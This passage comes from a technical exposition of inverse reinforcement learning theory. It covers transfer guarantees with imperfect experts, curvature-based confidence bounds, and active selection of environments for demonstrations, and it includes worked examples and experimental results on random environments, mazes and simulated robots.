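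When transitions are random, d* can be much larger. The features along a trajectory vary because both the expert's actions and the environment's responses are random. Σ includes both sources of variation, but C includes only the variation from the expert's actions. Suppose the expert chooses once between two actions, which lead to a good state with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The unknown weight θ is the reward of the good state. Near θ = 0, the curvature is 0.0025/τ and the variance of reaching the good state is 0.25, so d* is 100τ although there is only one weight to estimate. The algorithm infers the preference from how often the expert reached the good state, which depends mostly on chance. Inferring it from the expert's chosen actions would take about a hundredth of the data.

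Maximum likelihood chooses the reward whose optimal policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability. With deterministic transitions, this is equivalent to minimizing the suboptimality objective. With random transitions, the maximum likelihood objective may not be convex, so a search for its minimum can get stuck. The paper gives an example with a single two-step trajectory in which the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at one reward and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them. It is not known whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally feasible under random transitions. The paper is purely theoretical.

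The new theorem concerns one environment and doesn't by itself give a transfer guarantee. If the same rate held for two sources, the required number of demonstrations would grow like 1/ε̂ instead of 1/ε̂². Apart from constants, this would reduce the first row of the sample-size table from 10⁴³ to about 10²⁰, and the last row from three billion to a few thousand. Even the faster rate can't compensate for the worst-case value of σ.

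### Imperfect experts

So far the experts have been exactly optimal for r^E. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour relax this by allowing a misspecification error ε_mis. They require that, for every reward in the class, the regularized value of an expert's actual behavior differ by at most ε_mis from that of the behavior that is optimal for r^E. The algorithm then returns a reward r̂ under which the optimal behavior for r^E is within

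ε̂ + 2Kε_mis

of optimal in every source. The transfer theorems apply with this sum in place of ε̂. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but leave the second term unchanged, so the two-source bound never falls below 2Kε_mis/[ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]. In the example with β = 0.75 and the most favorable constants (ησ = 1), this is 42ε_mis. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require ε_mis to be below 0.0024. The term grows with K because the objective adds up the mistakes of all experts, so including a careless expert can weaken the guarantee.

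In the case with one state and rewards 0 and 2, suppose that the expert chooses at random 10% of the time because of inattention. Overall, it then picks the better action 84% of the time instead of 88%. Even with unlimited data, the learner infers a reward difference of 1.68 instead of the true 2.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* doesn't assume that the expert is optimal for any reward, so the estimate converges to θ*, the reward in the class that best fits the expert. The KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions is at most a constant times the divergence under θ*, plus a term of order 1/N. This bound is useful for imitation in the same environment, but transfer depends on whether θ* is close to what the expert wants, which the theorem doesn't address.

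With one source and an unrestricted reward class, the data can't reveal such a problem, because every policy π that uses all actions is optimal for the reward τ log π. Two sources provide a partial check. In the example, the experts' policies have four free parameters, one for each state and source, while the reward has only three, ignoring an additive constant. In each source, the actions in state 1 have the same consequences, so experts who share a reward must choose between them with the same probabilities in both sources. If the observed frequencies differ by more than sampling noise, no single reward explains both experts. But if both experts have the same habit of favoring action 1 in state 1, their behavior passes this test, and the learner will attribute the habit to the reward.

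## Bounds based on curvature, and choosing which dynamics to observe

The guarantees so far assume fixed source environments, but a learner can often choose them. A robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or friction, whereas every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) lets the learner pick a new environment after each round of demonstrations. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the rewards that might explain the data. For each available environment, it computes the lowest average regret that any single policy could achieve under this distribution, and it requests the next demonstration where that regret is largest. In a maze task, the learner located all three rewarded squares after seeing the expert in three mazes chosen this way, but not after seeing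 three random mazes or the same maze three times. The paper gives no bound on the number of demonstrations.

Villin and colleagues, including Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, prove such a bound. It uses the curvature of the optimal value at the expert's reward instead of the worst-case constants η and σ and the angles between pairs of environments. This curvature measures how much each environment reveals about each part of the reward.

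### Curvature as information

The setting is similar to that of *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with H steps per task, Shannon entropy at a known temperature τ, and a reward that is linear in known features, r^E(s,a) = ⟨θ^E, φ(s,a)⟩. Each feature vector has norm at most B_φ, and the unknown weight vector θ^E has norm at most B_θ. Giving every state-action pair its own feature covers all rewards of bounded norm. There is a finite set of dynamics, and each member P now includes a starting distribution. In each of n rounds, the learner picks one member and observes m expert trajectories there. The goal is to find a reward whose transfer regret is small in every member of the set.

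Let C_P(θ) be the Hessian of the optimal regularized value under P as a function of the weights. As in the analysis of a single environment, its value along a direction v is

vᵀ C_P(θ) v = E[⟨v, Z⟩²]/τ,

where Z is the sum of feature advantages along a trajectory of the optimal policy. If v were the reward, ⟨v, Z⟩ would be the amount by which the actions taken beat the policy's average. When v makes some actions better than others, adding a little of v to the reward changes the expert's behavior, and the curvature is positive. When v makes no difference to any choice, the curvature is zero, and no number of demonstrations under P reveals how much of v the reward contains.

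The directions of zero curvature are therefore the undetermined part of the reward. They consist of shaping terms and of changes in states that the agent cannot reach. They are the same for every θ, so a learner who knows the dynamics can find them before the first demonstration by computing the Hessian for the uniform policy. The directions perpendicular to them form the identifiable subspace of P. Let d_I be the dimension of the space that the identifiable subspaces of all available dynamics span together. (Villin and colleagues write d_U.)

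A small example shows what curvature adds to angles. An expert in a hall chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a room with reward 0. The right door leads to room 1 in environment A and to room 2 in environment B, and the learner doesn't know the reward of either room. Suppose both rewards are in fact zero, so the expert picks each door half the time. With τ = 1, the curvature under A is 0.25 for the reward of room 1 and zero for the reward of room 2. Under B, the two values are swapped.

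Suppose the right door in B instead leads to room 2 only one time in ten, and otherwise to the empty room. The undetermined direction is still the reward of room 1, so every principal angle stays the same. But the curvature for room 2 falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, so it takes a hundred rounds to collect as much information as one round gives in the original B. A strong preference also lowers the curvature, as in the earlier one-state example. If room 2 had a reward of 5 in the original B, the curvature would be 0.0066.

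### A confidence ellipsoid

After k rounds, the learner computes its estimate θ̂_k by minimizing the sum of the suboptimality objectives from all rounds. Each term uses only the component of the weights in the identifiable subspace of that round's dynamics. In the earlier multi-expert algorithm, sampling noise can cause drift along shaping terms, which this projection removes.

Let C_k be the sum of C_P(θ^E) over the dynamics observed in the first k rounds, and let λ_k be the smallest curvature of C_k along any unit vector in the d_I-dimensional space. Villin and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

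(θ̂_k − θ^E)ᵀ C_k (θ̂_k − θ^E) ≤ ρ_k²,  ρ_k² ≈ 40 d⋆ log(3d⋆km/(τδ))/m,

for all rounds k after a warm-up. The true weights therefore lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is narrow where the learner has collected much information and wide where it has collected little. Larger batches shrink the ellipsoid through ρ_k, and additional rounds shrink it through C_k.

The effective dimension d⋆ is d_I times the largest ratio of the sampling variance of the expert's features to the curvature, over all identifiable directions and available dynamics. As with a single environment, d⋆ is smallest when only the expert's choices are random, where it equals τd_I.

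The warm-up ends at the first round n_δ in which

λ_k ≥ 2M²ρ_n²,  M = B_φ H(H + 1)/τ.

Here M is the pseudo-self-concordance constant, which limits how fast the curvature changes with the weights. Once the condition holds, the estimate is close enough to θ^E in every identifiable direction that the curvatures at the two points differ by at most a factor of e. The choice of dynamics can depend on earlier data, which previous results for a single environment did not allow.

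### Information gain and regret

An error matters in an environment only to the extent that behavior there responds to it. The relevant comparison is between the curvature under P and the curvature collected so far. The information gain of P is the largest ratio of the two,

g_k(P) = max over v of (vᵀ C_P(θ^E) v) / (vᵀ C_k v),

where v ranges over the identifiable directions. After the warm-up, the transfer regret in every available environment satisfies

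SubOpt_P(r^E, RL_P(r̂_k)) ≤ g_k(P) ρ_k².

To prove the bound, let u = θ̂_k − θ^E. The regret is the Bregman divergence of the optimal value between the two rewards, which is an average of the curvature along the line between them. The curvature varies little over this distance, so the regret is at most uᵀC_P(θ^E)u. By the definition of the gain, this is at most g_k(P) · uᵀC_k u, and the ellipsoid bounds uᵀC_k u.

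In the example with two doors, suppose the learner has spent nine rounds in A and one in B. The collected curvature is 9/4 for room 1 and 1/4 for room 2, so the gain is 1/9 for A and 1 for B. Another round in A would lower A's gain to 1/10 and leave B's at 1, while another round in B would halve B's gain. The round in B would also help in an environment where the right door leads to either room with equal probability, lowering the gain there from 0.28 to 0.15.

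The same calculation works for the two-state example used throughout, because the Hessian has an analogous form in the discounted model. For small errors, the regret in the target is at most the gain times the sum of the experts' regrets under r̂ in the two sources, or twice the gain times their average. The table compares this multiplier with the factor from the angle θ₂. The two-source theorem also multiplies that factor by 1/(ησ).

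| β | Factor from the angle, 1/sin²(θ₂/2) | Twice the gain of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98,000 | 6,300 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 55 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 4.6 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 2.0 |

Both columns grow like 1/β² as the second source becomes less informative, so curvature doesn't make a poor source better. It does remove the constant 1/(ησ), which was 6 × 10¹⁷ for Shannon entropy. The comparison is slightly uneven because the angle covers every possible target and the gain covers only this one. At β = 0.75, a wrong reward difference between the two actions in state 1, where the target agent spends 94% of its time, replaces the reversed reward as the error that limits transfer.

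### Cycling first, then querying the largest gain

The regret bound suggests observing the expert wherever the gain is largest. The learner cannot compute the gain exactly, since it depends on θ^E, and an early estimate may be far off. Villin and colleagues therefore use two phases:

1. During the warm-up, cycle through all available dynamics in turn.
2. Afterwards, compute the gains with θ̂_k in place of θ^E, observe the expert where the estimated gain is largest, update the estimate and repeat.

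If the set contains |𝒫| dynamics, the warm-up takes at most |𝒫| · ⌈2M²ρ_n²/λ⌉ rounds, where λ is the value of λ_k after one full cycle.

The guarantee for the second phase requires m ≤ d⋆H²/τ trajectories per round and a warm-up that uses at most half of the rounds, n ≥ 2n_δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the transfer regret after n rounds is then at most a constant times

d⋆ d_I log(nm) log(d⋆nm/(τδ)) / (nm)

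in every available environment. The regret thus falls in inverse proportion to the total number of trajectories nm, apart from logarithms, and the number of available dynamics affects only the length of the warm-up. The limit on m reflects that more trajectories in one round reduce noise but don't add a new environment to C_k. Beyond that limit, larger batches no longer improve the bound.

The proof tracks the determinant of C_k on the d_I-dimensional space. A larger determinant means an ellipsoid of smaller volume. Observing dynamics with gain g multiplies the determinant by at least 1 + g. Each eigenvalue of C_k grows at most linearly with the number of rounds, so the logarithm of the determinant grows by at most about d_I log k, and large gains must become rare. Since the rule always picks the largest gain, and gains never increase, all gains fall roughly like d_I/k.

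Cycling lacks this property. Suppose that nine of ten available environments are copies of A and the tenth is B. After 100 rounds of cycling, the learner has seen B only ten times, so the gain from B is 1/10. The active rule soon divides its rounds about equally between the two kinds, so after 100 rounds both gains are about 1/50. In general, cycling can leave a gain of |𝒫|/n, while the active rule reduces it to about d_I/n.

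The actual regret is far below the guarantee. For the 100 rounds above, with one trajectory each, a second-order calculation gives an expected regret in B of about 0.05 after cycling and 0.01 after an equal split. The formula g_k(P)ρ_k² with δ = 0.05 gives 15 for the equal split. The guarantee doesn't apply yet, because the warm-up condition requires about 425,000 rounds in each kind of environment.

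The product d⋆d_I also seems larger than necessary. With deterministic transitions it equals τd_I², while the rate for a single environment is proportional to τd. The same second-order calculation gives an expected regret of τ/(2m) times the sum of the curvature ratios over all directions, which is the trace of C_k⁻¹C_P. Villin and colleagues relate their rule to the theory of optimal experimental design, which Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz founded. According to that theory, some division of the rounds keeps this trace at about d_I/n for every available P. The expected regret would then be about τd_I/(2nm), which is proportional to d_I rather than d_I². The extra factor arises because the proof allows the whole error to point in the worst direction for each environment.

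The trace also connects the two selection rules. If the expert and the regret both include the entropy term and the remaining uncertainty is small, the average regret that Kleine Buening and colleagues maximize is proportional to the trace. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the learner selects by the trace, or by log det(I + C_k⁻¹C_P), instead of the largest ratio. The rules then differ mainly in computation. The earlier rule requires solving new reinforcement learning problems for every candidate environment and reward, and the number of these problems grows quadratically with the number of rounds. The curvature comes from simulating policies already computed during reward estimation.

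### Targets outside the available set

For a target that is not in the set, part of the reward error may lie in directions that none of the available dynamics identify. Let g_⊥(P) be the largest curvature of the target along such a direction. The regret is then of order

d⋆d_I/(nm) + g_⊥(P) B_θ²,

again up to logarithms, and under the same conditions on m and n. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations. The second is a bias that only a different set of dynamics can reduce, and it disappears when the available dynamics together identify everything that matters in the target.

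The bias appears in a new target where the right door leads to a third room with reward 1. Neither A nor B gives any information about this room, so the estimate of its reward stays at its starting value, zero. The expert would take the right door 73% of the time, but the learner's agent takes it 50% of the time and has a regret of 0.12, no matter how many demonstrations the learner has seen in A and B. If the door led to the third room only one time in ten, the curvature would be about a hundred times smaller and the regret would be only 0.00125.

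When the set has a single member, g_⊥(P) is at most the target's largest curvature times sin²θ_max. The bias then has the same form as the floor in the one-source theorem, with the target's actual curvature in place of 1/η.

The short form of this result omits two factors that depend on the target. One compares the target's curvature along the covered directions with that of the available dynamics. The other grows roughly like exp(2MB_θ sin α), where α is the largest angle between the target's identifiable subspace and the covered space. In the experiments described next, M is 202,000 and B_θ is 1, so at α = 1° the exponent is about 7,000. The curvature approach therefore avoids the earlier worst-case constants only for targets that the set fully covers, and if even one direction is slightly uncovered, the proven bound is as uninformative as those constants.

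### Random environments with controlled angles

Villin and colleagues tested the method on their sets of ten environments with controlled principal angles, introduced earlier. The expert had a temperature of 0.05 and acted for 100 steps. Each method observed one trajectory per round for 100 rounds, and the two-phase rule used a third of the rounds for warm-up. Both versions of active selection chose environments by the log-determinant. The researchers then optimized each recovered reward in 1,000 new environments with random transitions and recorded the largest regret. The table shows averages over 20 runs, multiplied by 100.

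| Method | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the first round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase rule | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

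Using several environments matters most in the first column, but the choice among them makes little difference there. The active rule picked the ten environments about equally often, so it behaved almost like cycling. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the rule concentrated on environments from which rewards transferred well to the others, and on the one that differed most from the rest. This reduced the worst regret by about a third compared with cycling. Learning a reward in only one environment did worse than copying the expert's policy there.

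Pairwise angles don't explain the difference between the two columns. The average θ₂ was 33° in the arbitrarily diverse sets and only 1.7° in the uniformly diverse ones, so under the two-source theorem one would expect the arbitrarily diverse sets to transfer better. But their regret in new environments was more than four times as large. Villin and colleagues don't discuss this. One possible reason is that angles, unlike curvature, don't account for how often the expert visits each state.

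The warm-up that the theorem requires made regret worse in practice. On the arbitrarily diverse training sets, the worst regret rose steadily with the share of rounds spent cycling. A warm-up of one third raised it by about 15%, and cycling throughout roughly tripled it. An early estimate of the curvature is apparently good enough, perhaps because the active rule starts with environments that cover new directions anyway.

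Even the expert's reward seems to matter little for choosing among these environments. An offline variant selects all dynamics in advance, using the curvature for a uniform policy. With the trace as its criterion, it reached 12.64 on new environments after arbitrarily diverse training, almost the same result as active selection.

### Why unsolvable mazes were informative

The second experiment used sets of 100 random mazes on a 7 × 7 grid. The expert could move in four directions or wait, and it received a reward for waiting at any of three goals. In about a third of the mazes, walls cut off all the goals. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case regret that cycling reached after 100. The two-phase rule matched active selection without a warm-up after about 60 trajectories.

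The active rule often selected unsolvable mazes. If the goals are out of reach but the layout is otherwise open, an expert with an entropy bonus wanders at random. The expert would spend more time in any reachable cell that had a higher reward than the others, so its random behavior shows that all reachable cells are equally rewarding. This test is sensitive because the curvature is greatest when the expert has no strong preference. In a solvable maze, an expert with a low temperature walks to a goal and waits there almost all the time, so the later steps of the trajectory add very little information.

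A learner can gain information from some mazes the expert cannot solve. In an open area without goals, a learner that wrongly expects a reward can find out that there is none. Kleine Buening and colleagues' own rule could select such a maze, since acting on the wrong expectation there would cause regret. Their earlier statement that mazes the expert cannot solve "yield no information at all" is therefore too broad, though it is true for an agent shut into a single cell when rewards depend only on the cell.

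In the mazes, the offline variant did worse than cycling. It uses the curvature for a uniform policy, which can be very different from the curvature for an expert that heads straight for a goal. Choosing all environments in advance is therefore risky when the expert's preferences are strong relative to its temperature.

### Limits of the guarantees

The warm-up condition is the weakest part of the theory. In the experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the environments can identify at most 99 directions, since the constant always remains undetermined. If they identify all 99, the condition requires more than two billion rounds with one trajectory each, because it contains M², which grows with the fourth power of the number of steps. The experiment had only 100 rounds. The experiments therefore support the selection rule but don't test the guarantee.

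The analysis also assumes that the temperature τ is known. Using a wrong value causes an error that more demonstrations don't remove. If the relative mistake in τ is small and the rescaled reward stays within the allowed length, this error grows at most with the square of that mistake. The theory doesn't cover an expert with no entropy term, because M and the other constants grow without limit as τ approaches zero.

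All the environments in these experiments are small enough to list every state, and the learner can simulate each of them. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features in larger problems, but they haven't tested this. For continuous control, the available evidence comes from the regret-based rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which they combined with adversarial IRL, a method that learns the reward with neural networks. The learner observed 50 demonstrations in environments chosen from a set of 20. They then trained new policies on the recovered reward in ten unseen environments, where 0 stands for a random policy and 100 for the expert:

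| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

Choosing the environments deliberately helped in the maze and for the simulated swimmer. For the other two simulated robots, the whole improvement came from using several environments, and choosing them at random did slightly better, although the difference is within the margin of error.
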